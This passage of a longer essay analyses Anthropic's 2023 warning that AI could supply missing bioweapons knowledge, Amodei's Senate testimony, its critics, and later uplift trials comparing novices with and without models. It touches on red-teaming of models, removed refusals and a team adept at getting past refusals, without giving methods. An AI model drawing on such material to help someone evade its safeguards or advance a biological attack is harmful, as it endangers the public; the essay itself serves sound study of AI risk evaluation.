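The nearest published figure is in Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), which announced the new model two weeks before the biology post. On a large, general set of harmful prompts, Claude 2 was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. Anthropic didn't explain what had doubled or give the underlying rates. If the figure means half as many harmful responses, the rate could have fallen from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

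Anthropic published more evidence for its later safeguards. In May 2025, it released a report on the measures it used for AI Safety Level 3, the next level up. The section on how well they worked covered attacks by human red teamers, automated tests and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

Anthropic has also given a figure for how its safeguards affect ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update intended to reduce false alarms. In the company's tests, the system switched to a less capable model in response to biology questions about 85% less often after the update. Anthropic published no similar figures in 2023 for the dangerous answers its filters stopped or the harmless questions they blocked.

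## The argument put to the White House and the Senate in 2023

Anthropic took its findings to the government before it published them. According to a Bloomberg article quoted by Chemjobber, the company gave Casagrande free rein to brief officials. In the spring of 2023 he carried a black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. The box, which Bloomberg Law describes as slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, held a dozen test tubes with the ingredients of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly. Casagrande told the officials that chatbots could help terrorists choose an agent and obtain the materials, and that AI would soon be able to devise new and possibly worse agents.

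### What the test tubes showed

Accounts differ on which chatbot gave the advice. Bloomberg reported that Claude suggested pathogens and gave tips on buying the materials, and that Casagrande asked Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer, to buy the synthetic DNA for one of them. In April 2026, The New York Times reported that Esvelt had asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen. He then reportedly packed the unassembled pieces in a box, which a colleague took to the meeting. Both chatbots may have played a part, but each account mentions only one. If the advice came from ChatGPT, the demonstration did not come from Anthropic's tests on Claude.

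Chemjobber was unimpressed, and joked that Casagrande could have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant and made the same claim. Both contain DNA, but neither is close to being a weapon. Bloomberg noted that the materials were not infectious without technical laboratory work. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, made a similar point to The New York Times about viruses in general, comparing them to fine clocks and asking whether a do-it-yourselfer could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together.

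The objection is sound, but the box did support the narrower claim that a chatbot had helped choose an agent and shop for it, and that the order had arrived. Those are early steps, and Esvelt, who took them, is an expert. He could have spotted a wrong answer, and a supplier had little reason to suspect him. Neither account describes anyone trying the same exercise with only a search engine, so the box could not show how much the chatbot had added.

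The demonstration also exposed a weakness in the sale of DNA, which governments can address without regulating chatbots. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy designed to make companies screen buyers of genetic components that could be used in a biological weapon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Trump administration had since cast doubt on that policy and had revoked a 2023 executive order on AI that called for stronger biological safeguards.

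### Amodei's argument, step by step

On July 25, Amodei testified alongside two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In his written testimony, he grouped the risks of AI by timing: bias, misinformation and similar problems were already present, large-scale misuse of science might come in two to three years, and AI systems that escape human control might come later. He spent most of his opening statement on misuse, particularly in biology.

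The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, contains what he said aloud. The written and spoken versions together make this argument:

1. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialized knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks.
2. The scarcity of this knowledge helps prevent attacks.
3. Current AI systems can supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably".
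4. If progress continues on trend, there is a substantial risk that AI will be able to supply the rest in two to three years.
5. Many more people could then carry out large-scale biological attacks.

The red teaming directly tested only what current systems could do. Anthropic and its experts had decided which knowledge was scarce, and why that mattered, before they questioned Claude. The forecast combined the red teaming results with a trend across AI.

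### Is the knowledge really missing from Google?

Claude learned from text, much of it from the internet, but it might still provide information that a Google search would not turn up. It could combine pieces of an answer that are scattered across many papers and that a beginner would not know how to connect. It might also work out an unpublished step from related ones. Amodei did not say which he had in mind. The second is more serious because it gives an attacker something they might never have found, whereas combining scattered pieces saves them time.

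Anthropic did not publish a comparison with a search engine, and Casagrande later wrote that his team's work could not settle whether a model was the better source. In the autumn of 2023, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argued in *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) that the wider literature had the same gap. The blogger had followed up every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a Center for the Governance of AI paper that argued some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, in a form that anyone can download, run and modify.

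1a3orn proposed two tests for such claims. The model must provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a significant obstacle to making a weapon. If knowledge accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty, even a perfect tutor removes only 0.1% of it.

The evidence did badly on the first test. In the most frequently cited experiment, students without graduate training in science asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and got the names of possible agents and general advice on obtaining them. The experiment had no comparison group using a search engine. A later experiment gave people with some training in biology an open model whose refusals the researchers had removed. The participants found several of the necessary steps but not all of them. The researchers had already mapped out the steps from online resources and scientific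 papers, but they did not measure how far the participants would have got using those sources without the model.

The researchers answered that models make existing information easier to find and understand. 1a3orn replied that if Google's search method had not been invented until 2020, someone could have used the same argument to ban search engines.

1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best evidence in the set, and "more than zero evidence" that future open models could add to the risk. But outsiders could not see the data behind them. Anthropic did not say in its post whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same answers online, or whether the model would still have helped someone who had textbooks and journal subscriptions. The policy paper also cited a Washington Post article about Amodei's testimony, but this was not an independent source because it came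 from the same study.

In a comment replying to 1a3orn, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization whose staff had worked on the experiments, pointed to information hazards, which are risks that come from spreading true information. The employee said people in the field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share, such as a realistic path for a non-expert, so a critic who sees only the published part will underestimate their case. The employee also admitted that secrecy makes errors harder to deal with, because someone can misread a secret example and be wrong.

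1a3orn accepted much of this, but thought that an organization asking for laws based on secret evidence has to meet a higher standard. It should explain its reasoning clearly, say what would prove it wrong, and pay trusted critics to examine its work. Amodei's offer of private briefings partly met this standard. A senator could ask for the details, but would need a skeptical biologist present to judge them.

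Other commenters said that 1a3orn was attacking a claim about current models when the policy paper was about future ones. A footnote in the paper says that it does not claim existing models are too risky. 1a3orn conceded paying too little attention to the distinction, but added that the paper made claims about the distant future and then recommended policies to start soon. One of the researchers behind the later experiment agreed that it lacked a search-engine comparison and so did not show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts, but still expected future models to do so.

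Another commenter pointed out that someone can learn to build a web app from free material online, but asking ChatGPT to build it is far easier. If the same is true of biology, models could matter a great deal even if every fact is already public. But this argument gives up Amodei's first premise, because it is about knowledge that takes effort to find rather than knowledge that people cannot find.

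### Does scarce knowledge prevent attacks?

Amodei made this claim only in his spoken statement, where he called the need for expertise "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the George Mason University researcher who interviewed former weapons scientists, agrees that knowledge is the main barrier but disagrees about what kind of knowledge.

In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that civilian skill in biology does not transfer easily to weapons. When the Soviet Union staffed a new institute in the 1970s with leading civilian virologists, they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American program told her that it started from scratch and that its scientists took about two decades to understand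 their agents well enough to use them as weapons. When she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could develop such weapons, they tended to say at first that it would be easy, but they changed their minds after she had them go through the process stage by stage.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a case in which written instructions were not enough. One institute designed a Soviet weapon that a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received detailed protocols and samples, but production still took five years. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three more years, and the finished weapon differed from the original design.

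She argues that individuals hold some of this knowledge, perhaps without knowing it, and that some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up. An AI model can supply only what someone can put into words. A novice can't tell when its advice is wrong, and even perfect instructions don't give anyone laboratory skills. If she is right, Amodei's claim about scarcity is true, but his conclusion does not follow from it, because a user could get every missing fact from a model and still lack the skills.

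She also criticizes threat assessments for looking only at the early stages of weapon development. This criticism largely doesn't apply to Gryphon's rubric, which covered the whole pathway, but for the later stages the rubric tested only whether Claude could answer questions about them.

There are several replies to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. She accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side, and Gryphon's expert had found Claude's troubleshooting advice as good as a postdoctoral researcher's. A model that answers questions at any hour might replace some of the help a visiting colleague provides. Her main cases also come from military programs that wanted large, dependable stocks, and a terrorist might settle for much less. Richard Moulange, an AI and biosecurity expert, went further in an 80,000 Hours interview that includes a section on the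 end of the tacit knowledge barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that people have made similar predictions since the 1980s, expecting each new biological technology to make expertise unnecessary.

Attackers may also have the skills already. Palacios doubted that an amateur could build a virus, but he told The New York Times that he worried about AI in the hands of experienced people. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that such people may find weaponizing a virus harder than making it, and that a chatbot's logistical advice could help them refine their plans. This supports a more modest version of Amodei's conclusion, in which AI helps trained biologists more than it helps the general public. Researchers have since run trials to measure how much it helps each group.

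### From some of the steps to all of them

Amodei based his forecast on three trends. According to his written testimony, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training algorithms was roughly doubling every year. He suggested multiplying the three as a rough measure of a system's power.

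At the low end, the total would grow by a factor of 2 × √2 × 2, or about 5.7, each year. At the high end, the factor would be 5 × 2 × 2, or 20. The total would therefore grow between 32-fold and 400-fold in two years, and between about 180-fold and 8,000-fold in three.

These figures describe what goes into a model. Predicting when a model will fill in "all the missing pieces" also requires knowing how much its answers to weapons questions improve with each increase in training. The red teaming suggested that larger models did better and that simulated earlier versions did worse. Both findings support the direction of the forecast, but Anthropic published no curve that could be used to estimate a date.

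The pieces still missing in 2023 may have been the hardest. A model that improves quickly on well-documented steps could stall on a step that few people have written about. Amodei's forecast relied on a good deal of judgment, though he called it "a straightforward extrapolation". The forecast was still a reason to prepare, because safeguards and laws take time and a moderate gain in accuracy can make a long chain of answers much more reliable.

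### How the forecast changed in the telling

Amodei repeated the forecast throughout the hearing, and the wording varied. Three of the spoken versions appear below with the written one.

| Where | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | A "substantial risk" that AI could fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years | "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" |
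| Opening statement | The same risk, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" | None |
| Answer to Senator Richard Blumenthal | Biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years" | None |
| Answer to Senator Josh Hawley | A target of 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024 | If nothing is restraining AI systems by then |

The condition matters because refusals and filters change what users can get from a model, even if the information remains in the model. The written forecast was about a world without such protections, but someone who heard only the opening statement could reasonably have concluded that the danger would arrive whatever companies did.

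Amodei warned in writing of more people having the "technical capability" for an attack, but when he spoke, he described more people carrying out attacks, which also requires materials, money and the desire to kill.

He may simply have been shortening a long document. Right after the forecast, he described Anthropic's safeguards and asked for legislation, which would make little sense if he thought nothing could help. Blumenthal also said he had read the written testimony. But the written and spoken forecasts need to be checked differently. If a model in 2026 had all the missing knowledge but reliably refused to share it, the written forecast would still hold, while the spoken one would look wrong.

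### What Amodei asked Congress to do

Amodei first asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. He wanted strict cybersecurity standards for companies like his own. Safeguards on Claude do nothing if someone steals the model and removes them, or builds a similar model without them.

Amodei also worried about open release, because a company can no longer monitor how people use its model, change it, or cut off a user once anyone can download it. He told the senators that the open models available in 2023 posed relatively limited risks, but that continuing to release larger ones was "a very dangerous path".

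His second request was that new models be required to pass safety tests during training and again before release, with national security risks as the top priority. In his opening statement, he said that third parties and government security experts should carry out some of the tests. The companies' White House commitments already included testing, but they were voluntary. He acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this might be necessary.

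Amodei also asked for money to develop better tests. He told Blumenthal that without good measurement, the rest of the regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp". He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, oversee the development of the tests, and he supported a proposed national research resource that would give more scientists the means to study AI.

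Of his requests, mandatory testing follows most directly from the red teaming. It would be useful even if his forecast was wrong, because good tests would reveal the error. The case for supply chain controls depended more on his wider views about competition with other countries. He argued that the controls would give the United States enough of a lead to regulate its own companies strictly.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends starting with export controls, which force a secret program to piece together equipment from incompatible sources, and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. She thinks any regulation of AI should wait for evidence about what scientists can do with it in the laboratory.

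### How senators and the press responded

Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, accepted the warning and made it stronger. In his opening remarks he said the most severe biological dangers were two years away and might come sooner. Later he described a superhuman AI, perhaps only a couple of years away, that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own". Amodei had treated people misusing AI and AI acting autonomously as separate risks, and Blumenthal combined them. In his reply, Amodei separated them again and said that truly autonomous models would probably take longer.

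Blumenthal wanted a new agency that could license high-risk AI development, enforce rules and pay for research. He used Anthropic's red teaming to argue that voluntary commitments were not enough. Amodei had apparently told him of another company that used graduate students for the same work, and no law required anything better. Asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, Amodei agreed that testers need a very high level of expertise, but he cared more about the rules being able to change as people learned which tests worked. For biology, he said, the key had been to use world experts and concentrate on a few things.

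In the same exchange, Blumenthal described the experts' work as a way to identify and mitigate the risks that Claude 2 might raise, and Amodei did not correct him. This is the most direct public evidence of which version the experts tested, though it is a senator's recollection of a conversation.

The other witnesses also supported regulation. Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, including a rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons. Bengio called for licensing and independent audits, and thought for-profit organizations should not run the research on countermeasures.

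Hawley, the senior Republican, asked who controlled Anthropic and did not ask about biology. Amodei said press reports of a $300 million investment by Google, for a stake of at least 10%, sounded broadly correct. Hawley thought control of AI by a handful of companies was a huge problem in itself. He was more receptive on the supply chain, and asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect chip supplies. Amodei answered that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years, longer than the two to three years he expected before some of the most frightening uses of AI.

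The senators' publicity reflected these interests. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, began its account of the questioning with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Hawley's office (2023), listed the role of large technology companies, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs.

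Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), a preview of the hearing, opened with Anthropic's reputation for caution. The Washington Post covered the testimony.

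## Uplift: whether a model helps more than the internet does

Amodei's case to the Senate depended on models helping more than the internet does, which nobody had yet measured. In its July 2023 post, Anthropic reported that Claude knew a good deal about biology. It also wrote that models without safeguards could speed up someone trying to misuse biology, compared with having only the internet, and could let that person do things they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic thought both effects were probably small but growing fairly fast. The post's list of future research included a "very important experiment" to measure how much faster a model makes someone than, for example, a search engine does.

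The claim was therefore the judgment of people who had spent a long time questioning the model, and it may well have been a good one. In December, Casagrande called the lack of large comparisons "a major shortcoming of our work so far".

Anthropic's sentence also made two separate claims, that a model could speed people up and that it could let them do something new. A model could easily do only the first. Researchers have to time people to test the first claim, and see whether more of them finish to test the second.

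### What a trial measures and a rubric cannot

A rubric score measures only the model's performance, while uplift also depends on how well people do without the model. A model that scores 80% adds little if people with a search engine and a free week would score 75%, but a great deal if they would score 10%.

In a well-run uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and the judges don't know which group produced each result. Random assignment keeps the more capable people from clustering in one group except by chance, and chance can have a large effect when the groups are small.

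The simplest summary is the risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. If 12 of 60 people succeed with the model and 6 of 60 succeed without it, the rates are 20% and 10%, and the risk ratio is 2.

With so few successes, the true ratio could be far from 2. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.0, so the data are consistent with a model that slightly hinders people or one that makes them five times as likely to succeed. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.5 and 2.7. When an interval includes 1, researchers say the result is not statistically significant. The model may still have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect.

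The difficulty of the task also affects the result. If half the people without a model succeed, the ratio can't exceed 2, however good the model is. If almost nobody succeeds in either group, the ratio depends on a handful of people.

### RAND's planning exercise with Gryphon

RAND ran an early comparison in the summer of 2023, and Gryphon helped design and carry it out. Gryphon supplied 18 of the 45 people who played the attackers and two of the eight judges, according to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024).

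The main comparison was an exercise conducted entirely on paper by 12 teams of three. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two models, which the researchers did not name.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined each plan's biology and operations scores into a viability score by multiplying them and taking the square root, which penalizes lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both gets a 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

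| Average score | Internet only | With model A | With model B | Both models compared with internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 0.75 lower (p = 0.37) |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 0.31 higher (p = 0.41) |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 0.22 lower (p = 0.64) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the models made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and all of these are well above that.

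Casagrande had given Senator Schumer's forum a different account about seven weeks before the final report came out. He said teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" but showed no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams. In the published results, the operational advantage is small for the two models together. It is larger for model A alone, at 0.88 points, but still not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

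Neither document explains the change. Casagrande may have been thinking of model A, or using earlier scores, since the judges scored each plan before and after a two-day meeting. The published figures don't support his "significantly", and his statement should not count as evidence of uplift.

The final result is also only weak evidence that models don't help. The published figures imply a 95% interval for the effect of model access on viability that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they could have detected only a difference of about one point or more, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But in an article on the limits of such studies, Walsh (2024) quoted RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", a much broader claim than 12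 teams can support.

The exercise is also an imperfect check on Anthropic's claim, because the claim was about models without safeguards and RAND's teams used models with safeguards in place. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. One team found it hard to use "even as a research assistant". Model B answered more readily, but its answers took time to check. The low scores partly reflect refusals, so they are weak evidence of what the same models could have done without safeguards.

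A team's members seem to have mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds and access to a model. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third was highly skilled at getting around refusals and came first, though its plan was scored by fewer judges and without the meeting that lowered the other teams' scores. The researchers found from its chat logs that its success owed little to the model; its members had read the scientific literature carefully.

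In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) took nearly the opposite view of newer models. They argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users toward a biological weapon. Examples can show that a model's guidance is good, but a trial is needed to show whether a novice could follow it and would have done worse without it.

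### OpenAI's and Anthropic's trials

In January 2024, OpenAI published a larger study in which 100 people did written tasks with either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, summarizes the result as at most a mild gain in accuracy that was not statistically significant. The first two controlled comparisons therefore found no clear effect, though neither could rule out a modest one.

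Anthropic later made the comparison it had called for, using newer versions of Claude. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes small trials in which Anthropic employees and people from an outside company, Sepal AI, wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used a preview version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it was less likely to refuse. That version is much closer to the unmitigated model in the 2023 claim than anything RAND tested.

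People with Claude seemed to do better than people with only the internet. But even the best plan written with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

Both findings can be true because the scoring sheet gives credit for partial progress. If a model improves a very bad plan, the score goes up even if the plan still doesn't work. How worrying that is depends on how far the plan is from working, which a ratio of scores doesn't measure.

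Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials with the two models showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon, and that this contributed to its decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. They also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants. At that size, one unusually able or diligent person can change a group's average.

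### Novices in a laboratory

All of these trials ended with a written plan, but the tacit knowledge objection is about the hands-on work of carrying one out.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the model group and one in the internet-only group completed the task. That is a risk ratio of 3, but if the four successes had fallen at random among the ten people, the model group would have done at least this well about a quarter of the time.

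The second attempts are harder to interpret. The paper reports one more success in the control group, which would bring its total to two of five, but gives the total as three of five. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what participants could have done alone.

During the preparations, volunteers used an earlier version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. This observation is more useful than the numbers because it shows that someone at a desk might have marked an instruction as plausible even though it was useless in the laboratory.

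Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were switched off for the study. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

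Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The researchers chose these tasks to model parts of a workflow for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used only safe substitutes and kept the steps separate so that the steps could not be combined to make anything dangerous.

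Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and operate the equipment without a teacher. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

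The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Both forecasts implied that models would more than double the success rate, and both greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without a model. Because so few people finished, the trial had little statistical power. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have failed to detect it nearly two times in three.

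Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that having a language model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of some positive effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, the best guess is a modest benefit, and a threefold gain on a typical task looks unlikely.

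The individual tasks help to explain where the benefit lay:

- **Growing cells.** With models, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% without. This narrowly missed significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5%, which was significant. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.
- **Assembling DNA.** The models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People who used them put in their first orders sooner, but the orders were correct about as often as the other group's.
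- **Partial progress.** Hong and colleagues split the four later tasks into 22 steps. More people in the model group reached each step, with one exception, which was finishing the DNA task.

This result is mixed for Anthropic's two 2023 claims. There is some evidence that models speed novices up, at least in one task, and help people get started. The trial found no evidence that models let novices complete a whole workflow they otherwise couldn't, but it was too weak to rule this out.

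Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, published a study in the same month that found a much larger effect. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems that people can solve on a computer. Most were difficult questions about laboratory methods, troubleshooting or advanced biology, and others required programming. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

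Ten participants without a scientific background worked through many questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet, so that each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one long task each, either with models or without.

The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues estimated that models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is roughly a fourfold rise in the odds, but about three and a half times as many correct answers.

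Odds ratios and risk ratios differ more when success is common. In Active Site's cell task, the risk ratio was 1.25 but the odds ratio was about 1.8. Comparing an odds ratio from one study with a risk ratio from another can therefore exaggerate the difference between their results.

Even after that correction, the effect is large. On a test of practical virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them is not quite fair, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups of novices.

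On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than novices who used models. For example, on a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. People often made the answers worse by rejecting a model's correct answer or failing to get its best one. Participants with models were also overconfident. They were right about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

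Only one set of problems, a long virology design task, showed no benefit from using a model. The internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%. The researchers suspect this is because they had given all the participants the key scientific paper. A mistake in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less certain. If the researchers are right, much of a model's value on such tasks lies in finding the right source, so someone who already has it gains little.

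Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. They took this as evidence that the safeguards barely slowed anyone down, which was not RAND's experience with model A. But most of the questions came from tests of difficult biology, which a legitimate researcher might also ask about, so participants might have met more refusals if they had been planning an attack.

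### Why the two results differ

The two studies took place at around the same time and used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference.

Chance could explain a little of the difference between the results. As a ratio of success rates, Zhang and colleagues' interval is about 2.4 to 5.3, which just overlaps with Active Site's 0.74 to 2.62. But Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study, and the differences between the tasks probably matter more than chance.

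On a written test, a novice who understands nothing can copy a model's answer and get full marks, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. To grow healthy cells in a dish, however, a person has to carry out each step, notice when something looks wrong, and describe the problem well enough for a model to help. Video demonstrations may be better than text for some of this, which would fit the popularity of YouTube.

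The expert who writes a test question has also already decided what the problem is and described it in the right technical terms. Active Site's novices had to find out for themselves what they needed to know. Many didn't use the models fully, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

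The models' unreliability also caused more problems in the laboratory than on tests, because more things have to go right there. A wrong test answer loses one mark, but a wrong choice of material can waste several days and block every later step.

People could disagree about which study is the better guide to the danger. A determined attacker would have more than eight weeks and might not be a novice. If they already had the manual skills and lacked only the specialized knowledge, the computer study would be closer to their situation. But Active Site's participants had a stocked laboratory and did not need to avoid attention. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

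The laboratory result seems more relevant to a lone novice, because an attack requires physical work. It suggests that scores on written tests overstate how much a novice gains. The computer study matters more for trained biologists, but its participants were also novices, so it doesn't measure how much trained biologists would gain.

### The choice of baseline

The trials so far compared a model with the internet, but Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compared two models. Beam is an open model, and Reflection AI wanted to know whether releasing it would add to the risk from open models already available. It chose Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, as the baseline.

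Twenty people with no scientific education beyond school took part, ten with each model. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only the model they were assigned. An expert scored the plans against a rubric with 14 weighted criteria.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of the difference came from one person with Kimi K3 who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been 1.1. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, so the median was zero for both models.

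Reflection AI reasonably treated this as slight evidence that Beam was no more dangerous than Kimi K3. It also concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish that because no group worked with the internet alone. The many zeros do suggest that most novices didn't get very far with either model in five hours, but the person who scored 56 might have done as well with a search engine.

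Beam also shows the gap between capability and uplift. On a written test about laboratory work with human pathogens, it scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models and about twice the score Reflection AI gives for human experts. But nine out of ten novices who used it scored nothing. Refusals may explain some of this, since Beam declined high-risk requests more often than most of the other models.

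A government can compare models with the internet to learn whether language models have made biological attacks easier. A developer deciding whether to release one more model can use a rival model as the baseline, to learn whether the release will make things worse. There is a real argument for this second baseline, because people would still have had Kimi K3 on their computers if Beam had been withheld.

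The weakness of comparing each model only with the one before it is that small increases add up. Suppose each new open model gives a novice 1.2 times the chance of success that the previous one did. Each developer could run a trial, find no significant difference from the previous model, and release its own. After five releases, the chance would be about 2.5 times what it was at the start, and no trial would have detected the change. Adding a third group that uses only the internet would guard against this.

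The internet baseline no longer reflects how people search, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Hong and colleagues had to block these answers, and Zhang and colleagues had their control group use a search tab that omits them. The "internet alone" in these trials is therefore closer to the internet of 2022 than to what an attacker would use today. It is still the right comparison for Anthropic's 2023 claim, which was about what language models add.

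## Near-term risk: the two-to-three-year forecast and what followed

The red teaming led to a forecast about near-term risk. On July 25, 2023, Amodei warned of a substantial risk that, without appropriate guardrails, AI systems would be able to supply all the missing knowledge in two to three years. The next day, Anthropic wrote that the risks might materialize in that time "rather than five or more" years. The forecast period therefore ran from July 2025 to July 2026 and has now ended.

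The forecast contains three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. Models will know the missing pieces. Tests on the models themselves can check this.
2. Novices will be able to use what the models know. Checking this takes trials with people.
3. More people will be able to attack. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded Amodei making this claim aloud at the hearing. An attack takes more than knowledge, so neither model tests nor trials can settle it.

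More people could become able to attack even if novices never do, because AI might mainly help people who already have laboratory training.

### Why the forecast is hard to refute

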